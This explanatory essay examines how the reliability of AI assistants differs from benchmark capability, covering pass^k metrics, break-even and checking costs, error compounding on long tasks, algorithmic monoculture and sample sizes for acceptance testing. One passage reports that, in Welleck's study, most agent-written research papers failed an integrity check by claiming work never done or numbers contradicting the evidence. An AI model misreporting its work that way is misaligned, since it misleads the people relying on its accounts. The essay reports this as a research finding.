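# Reliability as a measure of AI assistant quality beyond capability benchmarks

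## What reliability means and what a benchmark score leaves out

An AI assistant is a product that answers people's requests using a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text. Engineers call it an agent when it also acts through tools, for instance by looking up an order or booking a flight. People usually compare assistants by benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of test tasks that each one gets right, and commonly take a higher score to mean a more capable assistant. Capability here means what a system can do at least some of the time.

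Someone who depends on an assistant for work needs it to get the same task right on different days and when a colleague words the request differently. Reliability is how dependably a system does what its users require, for stated users and conditions. Two assistants can have the same benchmark score and very different reliability, and the usual way of computing the score hides the difference.

### How a benchmark produces its score

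A benchmark starts with a list of tasks, each with a defined input and a criterion for success. The assistant attempts each task, and each attempt is called a run (Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the word "trial"). A grader then decides whether the run succeeded. The grader can be a person, a program, or another language model working from written criteria. When an agent takes actions, a careful grader checks the result rather than the agent's report of it. For example, if the agent tells a customer that it has booked a flight, the grader checks whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Evaluators then divide successes by tasks, so 90 successes on 100 tasks give a score of 90%.

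That is a lot of decisions to fold into one number. Take the choice of tasks. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Evaluators often report a single percentage without saying which they mean. (And a particular user's questions may not resemble the benchmark's at all, in which case neither figure is much use to that user.)

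The grader can also be wrong. Anthropic describes a simulated flight booking in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the task's designers had planned, but the grader marked it a failure. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) separates a failure from the judgement that a failure occurred, because human raters disagree with one another and language models used as graders have biases, such as a preference for longer answers. A pass-or-fail grade also doesn't record how serious a failure is, so an awkwardly phrased email and materially wrong advice can each lose an assistant one point.

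Benchmark scores also usually come from a single run of each task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes this as standard practice for agents in research papers, model releases and public leaderboards. One run is not enough because a model can reply differently to the same request. It builds its reply a fragment at a time, typically picking each fragment by a weighted random draw. Engineers can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature, but they can't reliably eliminate it. Even at temperature zero, outputs still vary for reasons such as how the provider batches requests together on its machines, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators.

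So a typical score rests on one draw per task, and the averaging then discards the information about which tasks failed.

### The engineering sense of "reliable"

Engineers defined reliability long before language models existed. Electropedia's *reliability* (2015), an entry in the international vocabulary of electrical engineering, defines it as the "ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given interval, under given conditions". Nearly every phrase needs further detail before the definition can be applied. "As required" needs a specification, so that people can agree on what a failure is. The interval can be calendar time, operating cycles or distance travelled, as long as the unit is stated. For an assistant, the natural unit is often requests or whole conversations. The conditions include the mode of operation, the environment and the maintenance. For an assistant, they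 include the language people write in, the tools it can use and the version of the underlying model.

Zhao expresses the same idea as the probability that a service will do what its users require without failing during future use under stated conditions. The statement "The assistant scored 90% on a customer-service benchmark" summarises past attempts at selected tasks, whereas "At most one in a hundred of this insurer's customers who ask about a claim deadline next month will get a wrong date" is a forecast about particular people, and it can turn out false. Benchmark results can help support the forecast, but only with an argument that the benchmark's tasks, conditions and grading match what those customers will encounter.

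A highly capable system can still fail unpredictably. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that a less capable system can be highly reliable within its limits. A pocket calculator is an extreme example. According to Anthropic, as systems improve, tasks that developers once used to answer "Can we do this at all?" are later used to answer "Can we still do this reliably?"

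Safety is harder to separate from reliability. Zhao defines safety as freedom from intolerable harm, and security as protection against threats such as attackers. By this definition, an assistant that garbles one date in five is unreliable but may endanger nobody. Rabanser and colleagues instead count safety as one of four dimensions of reliability, alongside consistency, robustness and predictability, but they define it narrowly as how severe the consequences are when an agent breaks the limits set for it. They leave it out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide a rare disaster among many harmless runs. The disagreement seems to be mostly about classification, since both want severe failures examined separately.

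The word also has two everyday meanings that cause confusion, the first of which is uptime. An assistant that always responds but gives wrong answers has perfect uptime. An outage is also a failure to perform as required, but evaluators usually leave outages to the people who run the servers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of elementary questions, explicitly excludes them.

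The other comes from psychometrics, the science of testing people, where "reliable" describes the test rather than the person taking it. An exam is reliable if the same candidate would get about the same mark on another sitting or from another marker. Similarly, Bjarnason and colleagues ask how far a benchmark score would move if someone ran the whole evaluation again. A stable score can mislead, because an inconsistent assistant can still produce one. Suppose an assistant has a 90% chance of success on each of 1,000 tasks, independently. Its score will land between about 88% and 92% in roughly nineteen evaluations out of twenty, even though it has a one-in-ten chance of failing any given task each time it tries.

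### Two assistants with the same score

Suppose assistant A always solves the same 90% of the tasks in a benchmark and never solves the rest, while assistant B has a 90% chance of solving each task. If each attempts every task once, both will score about 90%.

Three measures help to distinguish capability from reliability. Pass@1 is the chance that a single run succeeds, averaged over tasks, and the usual benchmark score estimates it. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs at the same task succeeds. Pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. The reliability gap is the difference between pass@k and pass^k on the same tasks.

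If an assistant has probability ρ of succeeding at a task and runs are independent, the chance of k successes in a row is ρ^k. The chance of k failures in a row is (1−ρ)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1−(1−ρ)^k. Evaluators compute these for each task and then average over the tasks. For B, every task has ρ = 0.9, so pass^4 is 0.9^4, or 65.6%, and pass@4 is 1 − 0.1^4, or 99.99%. For A, ρ is 1 on nine tasks in ten and 0 on the other. Raising 1 or 0 to the fourth power changes nothing, so both of A's figures stay at 90%.

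Real systems tend to be mixtures, so the table also includes assistant C, which always solves 80% of the tasks and solves the other 20% half the time.

| Assistant | pass@1 | pass^4 | pass@4 | Reliability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the same 90% of tasks, always | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| B: every task, 90% of the time | 90% | 65.6% | 99.99% | 34.4 points |
| C: 80% of tasks always, 20% half the time | 90% | 81.25% | 98.75% | 17.5 points |

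Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, warn that applying these formulas to the overall average generally gives a different result from applying them to each task and then averaging. Raising a headline score of 90% to the fourth power gives 65.6%, which is right for B but 24 points too low for A. Any assistant with a pass@1 of 90% has a pass^4 between B's 65.6% and A's 90%, and the headline score alone isn't enough to determine where in that range it falls.

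A second run would begin to. On 1,000 tasks, A fails the same 100 both times. B fails about 100 each time, but only about ten tasks fail in both runs. With more runs, evaluators can estimate pass^k by counting. Say an assistant succeeds in nine runs out of ten at some task. There are 210 ways to pick four of those ten runs, and 126 of them avoid the failed one, so the estimate of pass^4 for that task is 126/210, or 60%. (Plugging the observed 90% straight into the formula would give 65.6%; that shortcut comes out too high on average.)

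*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, notes that the result gives the chance that k fresh attempts will all succeed only if the attempts are independent and the configuration stays fixed. A person who types "try again" under a wrong answer is not making a fresh attempt, because the model's input still includes the wrong answer.

Someone might hand an assistant the same kind of expense report on each of twenty working days. If that task is among the 90% A can solve, every report is right. If it isn't, every report is wrong, and the person has presumably stopped asking by the third day. With B, they should expect two bad reports in the month, on unpredictable days, and their chance of having none is about 12%. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that when failures fall on a fixed set of tasks that people can identify, they can target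 those tasks. They can send them to a human, for example. B could fail on any task, so someone has to check everything.

B does have one advantage, which is that asking again works, but only for a user who can recognise the right answer on sight. This is why pass@k became common in computer programming, where an automatic test can pick out the one working program from several attempts. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k for work where the successful attempt can't be picked out this way. If a refund has gone to the wrong card, it doesn't help the customer that three other attempts would have succeeded.

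Which assistant is more reliable depends on the operational profile, meaning the mix of tasks and conditions that a given group of users brings, and the benchmark score doesn't include that information. A is perfectly consistent, meaning it produces the same outcome whenever someone repeats a task under the same conditions, but this includes failing every time on the tasks it can't solve. A user who never needs those tasks gets 100% from A, while a user for whom they make up half the work gets 50%. Both users get 90% from B.

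### What can change from one answer to the next

In the example, the runs differed only by chance, but in ordinary use several things change at once. *Towards a science of AI agent reliability*, an essay for general readers by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan that accompanies the longer paper, compares the habit of running a benchmark once to stress-testing a car once in perfect weather and declaring it safe.

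The run itself can vary, through the random draws and machine-level effects described above, with everything the user controls held still.

Robustness is the ability to maintain performance when the wording or conditions vary but the task stays the same. For example, one customer might write "cancel my subscription" and another "end my plan", a database might return its columns in a different order, or a tool might time out.

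People with the same need differ in language, expertise and conversation history. Yao and colleagues wanted an airline's agent to behave consistently across different kinds of users with the same request. Users also differ in what they require, so an answer that is good enough for one may be a failure for another.

An assistant's reliability can also change over time, because a provider can replace the model, edit the standing instructions that precede every conversation, or change which documents the assistant searches, often with no visible sign to the user. Zhao therefore treats a reliability claim as tied to a version of the service, to be reassessed when the service or its use changes.

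The kinds of evidence about reliability differ in which conditions vary. Asking an assistant the same question many times varies only the run. Controlled tests can change the wording, the tools or the apparent identity of the user while keeping the underlying task the same, and comparisons across releases change the model. In trials with members of the public, both the people and the wording vary. In records of assistants in service, everything varies at once. This is closest to what users experience, but it also makes it hardest to tell what caused a particular failure.

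## When dependable performance is worth more than peak performance

How much an assistant's failures matter depends on their consequences for the user, which a simple model can describe with two quantities: the benefit B of a correct answer, compared with doing without the assistant, and the loss L from a wrong answer that nobody notices. If the assistant is right with probability p and the user acts on every answer, the average value of a request is pB − (1−p)L. This is positive only if p is greater than L/(B+L), the break-even success rate.

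With B = 1 and L = 9, the break-even rate is 90%, so someone who never checks the answers would be better off with no assistant than with one that is right 89% of the time. If a mistake does only as much harm as a correct answer does good, the break-even rate drops to 50% and the same assistant is well worth having.

In their essay for general readers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that an agent working alone in a high-stakes setting has to be right between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time before the pattern of its failures stops mattering. In the model, those are the break-even rates when a mistake does 999 and 99,999 times as much harm as a success does good. Ratios that high could be right for an agent managing an industrial plant, which is one of their examples, but would be absurd for a coding assistant that sometimes suggests a bad variable name. Rabanser et al. also allow a "discount"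 for tools whose output somebody reviews.

Most benchmarks implicitly set L to zero. They award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help the score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) found this all-or-nothing grading in nine of ten popular benchmarks. The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1−t) points for each mistake. With t = 0.9, the deduction is 9 points, which matches the example above. The paper concedes that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, which varies with the application and the users, so any single number on a leaderboard will be somewhat arbitrary.

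The person who decides whether to use the assistant may also not be the one who bears the loss. Suppose a worker and an employer each gain 1 from a success, but the worker loses 1 from a mistake and the employer loses 9. At a 70% success rate, the worker gains 0.4 per task on average and the employer loses 2. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows that rational workers can lower the quality of an institution's work this way even if they are neither overconfident nor lazy. Its model also predicts that a slight difference in two workers' ability to spot errors may lead one to do a task by hand and the other to delegate it completely.

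### When checking pays

Now suppose the user can check each answer at a cost c, and that the check catches every mistake, so wrong answers are discarded and do no damage. A request is then worth pB − c. Checking is better than using answers unchecked when (1−p)L > c, and better than having no assistant when p > c/B.

If a correct answer gains B = 1, using a wrong one loses L = 9, and checking subtracts c = 0.2, then checking is the best policy for any success rate between 20% and about 97.8%. An assistant that is right half the time is therefore quite useful, but only to someone who can check its answers. Checking is still better at a 90% success rate, where unchecked answers break even, because a checked answer is worth 0.7 at that rate and an unchecked one is worth nothing. Checking is never worth doing if c exceeds BL/(B+L), which is 0.9 here.

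More thorough checks take longer. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) works through a case where a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find an error and ten to repair it, while an error that slips through takes someone downstream 600 minutes to deal with. Checking is no longer worthwhile when fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. Above that level, a well-informed reviewer lets through the same 0.85% however good the assistant is. The reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each draft if 10% are faulty, and about four if 2% are. The better assistant saves time, but the finished work is no more accurate until the reviewer can safely stop checking altogether. Showing that it is safe to stop takes 352 audited drafts in a row without an error (at 95% confidence), and they must be the kind of drafts the reviewer handles.

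Overestimating an assistant's reliability can waste more time than it saves. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes per task at their desk, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra mistakes are counted. Lijo tested the prediction on an AI reviewer checking figures in company briefs. When told an error rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures than it did with the true rate, and let an error through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. People may behave differently. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) warns that optimistic messages based on benchmarks can lead users to check less or stop checking.

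An assistant can also reduce how much of its output people need to check. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) ran document tasks from financial services through several models and calculated how much of the output a person would have to review to keep remaining errors below 1%. A reviewer would have to check everything from a plain tool, which gives no hint about where to look. When the tool had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the share fell to 49%, although this kept errors within the limit in only 17 of 20 set-ups. The plain tool was slightly more accurate, at 96.2% compared with 94.8%, so ranking the two by accuracy would have put them in the wrong order for many users.

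### Long tasks

An agent that closes a company's monthly accounts has to get many steps right in a row. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one error ruins the task, an n-step task succeeds with probability p^n. A 100-step task therefore succeeds about 37% of the time at 99% per step, and about 90% of the time at 99.9% per step. Two agents with these per-step rates would score less than one percentage point apart on a benchmark of single steps.

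In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive the number of steps an agent can complete with probability s, which is about ln(s)/ln(p), where p is its chance of success at each step. An agent at 99% per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, but only about 10 if the user needs a 90% chance of success. At 99.9% per step, the figures are 693 and 105. On long tasks, then, dependable and peak performance are less distinct, because an agent becomes capable of the task by becoming dependable at its steps.

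In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production in which the success rates of the individual steps are multiplied together. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, because one faulty part can waste the value of all the others. Improving one step is therefore worth more when the other steps are good. Raising a step from 90% to 99% adds nine percentage points to the overall success rate if everything else always works, but only 4.5 points if everything else works half the time.

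*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this to machines that take over some of a worker's tasks. Automating one task changes the return from automating the others, so firms may automate tasks in bundles and in jumps, even if the machines improve smoothly. Workers' income can rise when only some tasks are automated, because the bottleneck tasks that people still do become more valuable.

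*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows that an O-ring model can still favour giving the AI a step it usually fails. In the paper's model, the AI runs a chain of steps, a person checks only the final result, and if the result is bad the whole chain runs again. In one example, the AI succeeds at three steps 95%, 30% and 90% of the time, so the chain succeeds in about 26% of attempts. Assigning each step separately to the person or the AI, whichever takes less time, would leave the first two to the person and take 35.4 units of time. Running all three through the AI takes 15.6, because a check takes 4 units and the chain needs about four attempts on average. This relies on the worker recognising a good result and on a failed attempt wasting only the time to check it, so it wouldn't apply to a chain that ends by sending a payment.

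The formula p^n assumes a constant error rate, independent errors and no recovery. It is a fairly good approximation. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared possible shapes of decline across 36 combinations of model and task, and geometric decay of this kind fitted best in 28. In the other eight, success fell off at a threshold, with strong models staying near-perfect until the task reached a critical length.

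There is good evidence that the error rate is not constant. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of words and numbers, told them which word to look up at each turn, and asked for a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first step, but without written reasoning, even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors later. Models that reason before answering did not show this effect.

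The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent has a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a person, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decay. He has since concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. Ruiqi Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish whether it does. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same falling curve, because the hard tasks tend to fail early and leave the easy ones. In Zhao's experiments with two open models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate even on the first steps, which were the same in both versions.

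The ability to recover from mistakes may matter most. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten does as well over 100 steps as one that makes mistakes on 0.1% of steps and fixes none. Current agents don't seem to recover dependably. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 2,518 recorded runs in which agents seldom noticed their own mistakes and often couldn't recover from the first one. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of the field, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". The 37% figure therefore illustrates how small error rates can become large ones but doesn't predict how any particular agent will perform.

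### When one success is enough

For some work, an assistant that is nearly always wrong can be extremely valuable. Suppose a mathematician wants a proof, and a program can check each attempt with very little computation. A system with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 99.4% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. The checker rejects the failures, so they only use computing time.

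If each attempt at a proof costs a to produce and c to check, and succeeds with probability p, trying until one works costs (a+c)/p on average. At a 5% success rate, that is the cost of twenty attempts, which is trivial next to the value of an important theorem. A dependable assistant that never solves problems this hard would not find the proof however many times it ran. Another argument for peak performance here is that a proof only has to be found once for everyone to use it, whereas an expense report has to be right for each person who files one.

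*AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in November 2026, on the third day of a run. The conjecture, a long-open mathematical problem, concerns how far quantum computers can outpace classical ones. Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, has verified the proof. Scott Aaronson, who co-posed the conjecture, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have also gone through it and understood it. The number of dead ends the system explored in the first two days doesn't affect the theorem.

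The case for peak performance is very strong where it applies, but the 99.4% figure assumes that the attempts are independent. Ruiqi Zhao cites an analysis of repeated runs collected by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents. In 83% of the sets of runs, all the runs succeeded or all failed, whereas independence would predict about 60%. In the extreme case, a system with a 5% average always solves one problem in twenty and never solves the rest, so 100 attempts are no better than one. The checker also has to check the right thing. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to make sure that the statement means what they intended.

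*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the share of tasks that are cheap enough to automate separately from the share whose results people can afford to verify, and the two need not grow together. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that there is a "growing chasm" between AI performance on easily verified tasks, where progress has been rapid, and on open-ended ones. If they are right, a run of famous proofs is a poor guide to how well assistants will plan a research project, for example.

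*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) used unpublished research directions from scientists at US national laboratories, who also supplied the conditions that an acceptable follow-up paper would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they reported work that was never done or numbers that contradicted the evidence. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) asked agents to discover a machine-learning technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement.

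These results are weaker evidence for valuing reliability over peak performance than they may seem. An agent that succeeded in none of 15 projects lacks peak performance as well as reliability. Owen and Bye's task also had a measurable outcome, so a success would have been fairly easy to recognise. This suggests that easy checking isn't enough by itself. Welleck's result does show how much work checking can take, since nobody can reject a plausible paper about invented experiments at a glance.

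(There is also work for which variation is part of the value. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a creative writing assistant that produced the same story every time would be terrible at its job.)

### Adding up over people

Everything so far has concerned a single user. Judging an assistant's worth to society requires combining the results of many users, and using the usual average is a moral choice that is easy to miss. The table shows invented success rates for three assistants, each serving two groups of equal size. The last column gives the worse-served group double weight.

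| Assistant | First group | Second group | Average | Worst-served group | Double weight to worse-served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| E | 99% | 81% | 90% | 81% | 87% |
| F | 99% | 88% | 93.5% | 88% | 91.7% |

D and E have the same average because averaging treats a point gained by people who already get good service as making up exactly for a point lost by people who don't. Judging by the worst-served group alone, which decision theorists call maximin, puts D clearly ahead of E. But it also puts D ahead of F, even though moving from D to F gives the first group nine points and takes only two from the second. Many people find that too strict. Prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, falls between averaging and maximin. If the second group's points count double, F comes first, then D, then E. Choosing the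 weight is difficult. D overtakes F once the second group counts for more than 4.5 times as much as the first, and the data can't show whether that is too much.

Success rates may also be the wrong thing to add up. With B = 1, L = 9 and no checking, D is worth zero to everyone. E is worth +0.9 per request to the first group and −0.9 to the second, so the second group would be better off without it. If L is only 1, E is worth 0.98 to the first group and 0.62 to the second. The 18-point gap then seems much less troubling, because both groups benefit, though the second benefits less.

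It also matters whether people know which group they are in. If the second group knows, its members can stop using E and lose nothing, while the first group still gains, so E is at least as good as D for everyone. If checking is possible and lowers the payoff by 0.2 per request, the second group will check instead of stopping and get 0.61, while the first group can skip the check and get 0.9. Under D everyone checks and gets 0.7. E then has the higher average and D is better for the worst-served, but either way the second group is much better off than when it trusted E blindly. People can't tell which group they are in from a single published average of 90%.

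### Consistent errors and shared errors

An obvious objection to valuing reliability is that consistency is worthless if the answer is consistently wrong. Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency on each task as (2p−1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task that the agent always solves scores 1, one that it solves half the time scores 0, and one that it always fails also scores 1. They designed the measure to be independent of accuracy and want evaluators to report the two together. A high consistency score on its own is therefore not a reason to recommend an agent.

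In the break-even model, consistency adds value only if it helps the user decide which tasks to delegate. With B = 1 and L = 9, assistant A from the earlier comparison, which always fails the same 10% of tasks, is worth nothing to someone who delegates every task. It is worth 0.9 per task, averaged over all tasks, to someone who does the failing 10% themselves, but they first have to find out which tasks those are.

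Errors can be hard to notice because repeated agreement looks like confirmation. Ahuja found that one of the answer keys in *The Checking Problem* was wrong because it put a client in a regulatory category even though the client fell just below the thresholds. Two models lost marks for correct answers, while a third appeared perfect because it made the same mistake as the key. Every automated check passed, and the error was discovered only because the result looked implausible.

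Shared mistakes become a larger problem when many organisations depend on one model. Suppose 1,000 clinics use assistants that each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, about ten clinics have trouble each day, and almost never more than 30. If all the clinics use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the average is still ten a day, but all 1,000 fail on one day in 100 and none fail on the rest. Neighbouring clinics can cover for ten that are in trouble, but not when every clinic is. A second opinion from the same model also gives less protection, because two independent assistants would both fail on one day in 10,000, while two copies of the same one would both fail on one day in 100.

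Algorithmic monoculture occurs when competing decision-makers, such as employers ranking applicants, all adopt the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), showed that this can make their decisions worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than what any one of them used before. Bommasani and colleagues, in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), focused on the individuals affected. If five employers each have a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting an applicant, independently of one another, only one applicant in 100,000 is wrongly rejected by all five. If all five rely on the same system, one in ten is. Each decision is equally accurate in both cases, so testing the system at any one employer would not reveal the difference.

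## Estimating how often an assistant will fail a particular user

The break-even model takes an assistant's success rate as given. Someone deciding whether to rely on an assistant has to estimate that rate for their own tasks rather than a benchmark's. Software engineers have an established method for this, and Xingyu Zhao argues that it also applies to language models, although every step is harder.

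The method starts from the operational profile, the users' mix of tasks and conditions, which John Musa introduced for conventional software in 1993. If P(x) is the share of requests that task x makes up and f(x) is the chance that the assistant fails at it, the chance that the next request fails is

Σ P(x) · f(x),

where the sum runs over all the tasks.

In conventional software, f(x) is usually 0 or 1, because a fixed program either always or never fails on a given input. Engineers still need probabilities, since they don't know which inputs cause failures or how soon a user will enter one. With a language model, f(x) can also take any value in between. P(x) depends on the user in both cases, and f(x) can too, so two people can have different failure rates with the same model.

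*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) turned this into HIP-LLM, a method for language models. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, got 90.9% right on a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages and 55.2% on a set of multiple-choice reading questions at high-school level. Someone whose questions were 80% of the first kind and 20% of the second would get a right answer about 84% of the time. With the proportions reversed, the figure drops to about 62%. The first person has a 17% chance of getting ten right answers in a row, and the second has less than 1%.

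These mixes are illustrations, since nobody has measured a user who asks questions in either proportion, and GPT-4o is an old model. The 55.2% also looks suspicious, because the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 82.0% on the same questions and the paper's plots rank the models in a different order from its table of scores. The arithmetic works for any pair of scores, but the operational profile matters less when the scores are close together. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0%, so it would score 89% and 85% for the same two users.

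Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also simulated a system with a known success rate of 58.6%, and estimated the rate using the true profile, a slightly wrong one, and one that copied the sizes of the test sets. All the estimates were within two percentage points of the true rate. With larger samples, all four statistical methods did slightly worse using the true profile than using the copied one. The copied profile presumably happened to give nearly the same average, so the simulation provides little evidence about users whose tasks are very different from the test set.

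### Testing to find faults and testing to accept a system

Someone testing software to find faults should pick inputs that seem likely to cause trouble, because each failure points to something to fix. Someone deciding whether to accept a system wants to know how often it will fail in use, so they should pick inputs in the proportions that users do, even if most of the tests pass and the developers learn nothing from them. Zhao compares the first to a driving instructor, who makes the learner repeat the manoeuvres they do badly, and the second to an examiner, who tries to see how the learner would drive on an ordinary day.

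The number of faults in a system is a poor guide to how often it fails. In a 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, Edward Adams found that about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use on average. People presumably noticed them because so many customers were running the same software. Fixing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, a tenth as many as fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

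Hard benchmarks use difficult tasks because easy ones no longer separate the best models. The results are useful for comparing models and for showing developers the models' weaknesses. But an assistant that fails 60% of these tasks might fail 2% or 20% of an office worker's requests, and the score isn't enough to tell which.

Evaluators can correct for a deliberately difficult test if they know how common each kind of task is in real use. Say they test an assistant on 500 conversations of a difficult kind that makes up 2% of real use, and 500 of everything else. The assistant fails 100 of the difficult ones and five of the others. The raw failure rate is 10.5%, but weighting each kind by its share of real use gives 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 1.4%. Testing extra difficult conversations and then reweighting the results is an efficient way to study rare but serious problems, but it can't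 account for kinds of task that the evaluators left out of the test.

### What a claim about reliability has to specify

Zhao works through a hypothetical customer-support assistant that reads a summary of the customer's account, answers billing questions and can recommend passing the case to staff, but can't change the account. The company will accept the assistant only if the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of serious failures is below 2.5% per billing dispute. The company also has to settle several other things for that threshold to be meaningful.

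| To specify | In the billing example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Users | The company's customers, with the mix of disputes, languages and circumstances they bring | Another mix gives another failure rate |
| Unit of use | One conversation, from a new dispute to an answer, a handover to staff, abandonment or a limit on length | A rate per reply is lower than a rate per conversation |
| Severity | Materially wrong guidance, disclosure of private account details, or a false report that the dispute is resolved | Otherwise a clumsy sentence counts as much as a wrong bill |
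| Grader | The scoring rules, and the people or model applying them | A stricter grader finds more failures in the same assistant |
| Version | The model, its standing instructions, the documents it searches and its filters | Evidence about one version may not hold for the next |
| Period of validity | A review date, and the changes that would trigger an earlier review | Customers' disputes change as well as the assistant |

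Whether an assistant meets a limit on serious mistakes can depend on whether the limit applies to replies or to whole disputes. An assistant that makes a serious mistake in 0.5% of its replies meets a 2.5% limit per reply. If a dispute takes six replies and mistakes are independent, about 3% of disputes contain a serious mistake, so the same assistant exceeds a 2.5% limit per dispute.

The definition of failure can also change which model looks better, and by how much. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compared models on 90 prompts, with 9,000 replies from each model. The ratios between the models' failure rates varied with the definition, because the broader definitions also counted problems such as gibberish.

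### Why the billing claim needs 119 conversations

Suppose the assistant's true rate of serious failures were exactly 2.5%. Each conversation would have a 97.5% chance of going well, so the chance of n independent conversations all going well would be 0.975^n. This first drops below 5% at n = 119, where it is 4.9%. If the company tests 119 independent conversations and none of them fails, it can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 2.5%. (The same calculation gave the 352 error-free drafts that a reviewer needs before it is safe to stop checking.)

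If one conversation fails, the company needs 188 conversations in total to support the same claim. It also has to choose the number of conversations before testing, because a team that keeps testing until it gets 119 successes in a row will eventually get them from almost any assistant.

The test is hard to pass even for an assistant that is reliable enough. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1% has only about a 30% chance of getting through 119 conversations without a failure. In Zhao's example, a test gives an estimated failure rate of 1.8%, with an upper bound of 2.9%. The company should not accept the assistant on that evidence, even though its true failure rate may well be under 2.5%.

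The number of conversations needed grows quickly as the limit gets stricter. A limit of 0.1% requires 2,995 conversations without a failure, and a limit of 0.001%, the strictest that Rabanser and colleagues suggest for agents working alone, requires almost 300,000. The 2.5% limit is fairly lenient, since a company that handles a million disputes a year could meet it and still have more than 20,000 serious failures.

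### Conversations that are not independent

The calculation assumes each conversation provides new information. Suppose the 119 conversations were 17 different disputes with seven runs of each, and the assistant either always handles a given dispute well or always fails it. Then the company has only 17 independent results, and the upper bound is about 16% instead of 2.5%. Conversations with different customers can also be related, for example if they concern the same botched price increase or if the assistant consults the same out-of-date document.

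*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) asked three models to read official web pages about nine chemicals and list the hazard warnings. Each model read each page ten times. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 90 runs. The upper bound on its failure rate would be 3.3% if the runs were independent, but it is 28% if the ten runs on each chemical count as one result. The second figure seems closer to the truth, because failures were concentrated on particular chemicals. The weakest model's 30 failures all came from three chemicals that it got wrong every time.

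Tunctürk and colleagues give the effective size of their sample as somewhere between 9 and 267, the number of usable runs across the three models. When they counted by chemical instead of by run, they could no longer tell whether the best model was more reliable than a majority vote of all three. (Repeating a task is still worthwhile for measuring consistency, which is a separate problem with its own error bars.)

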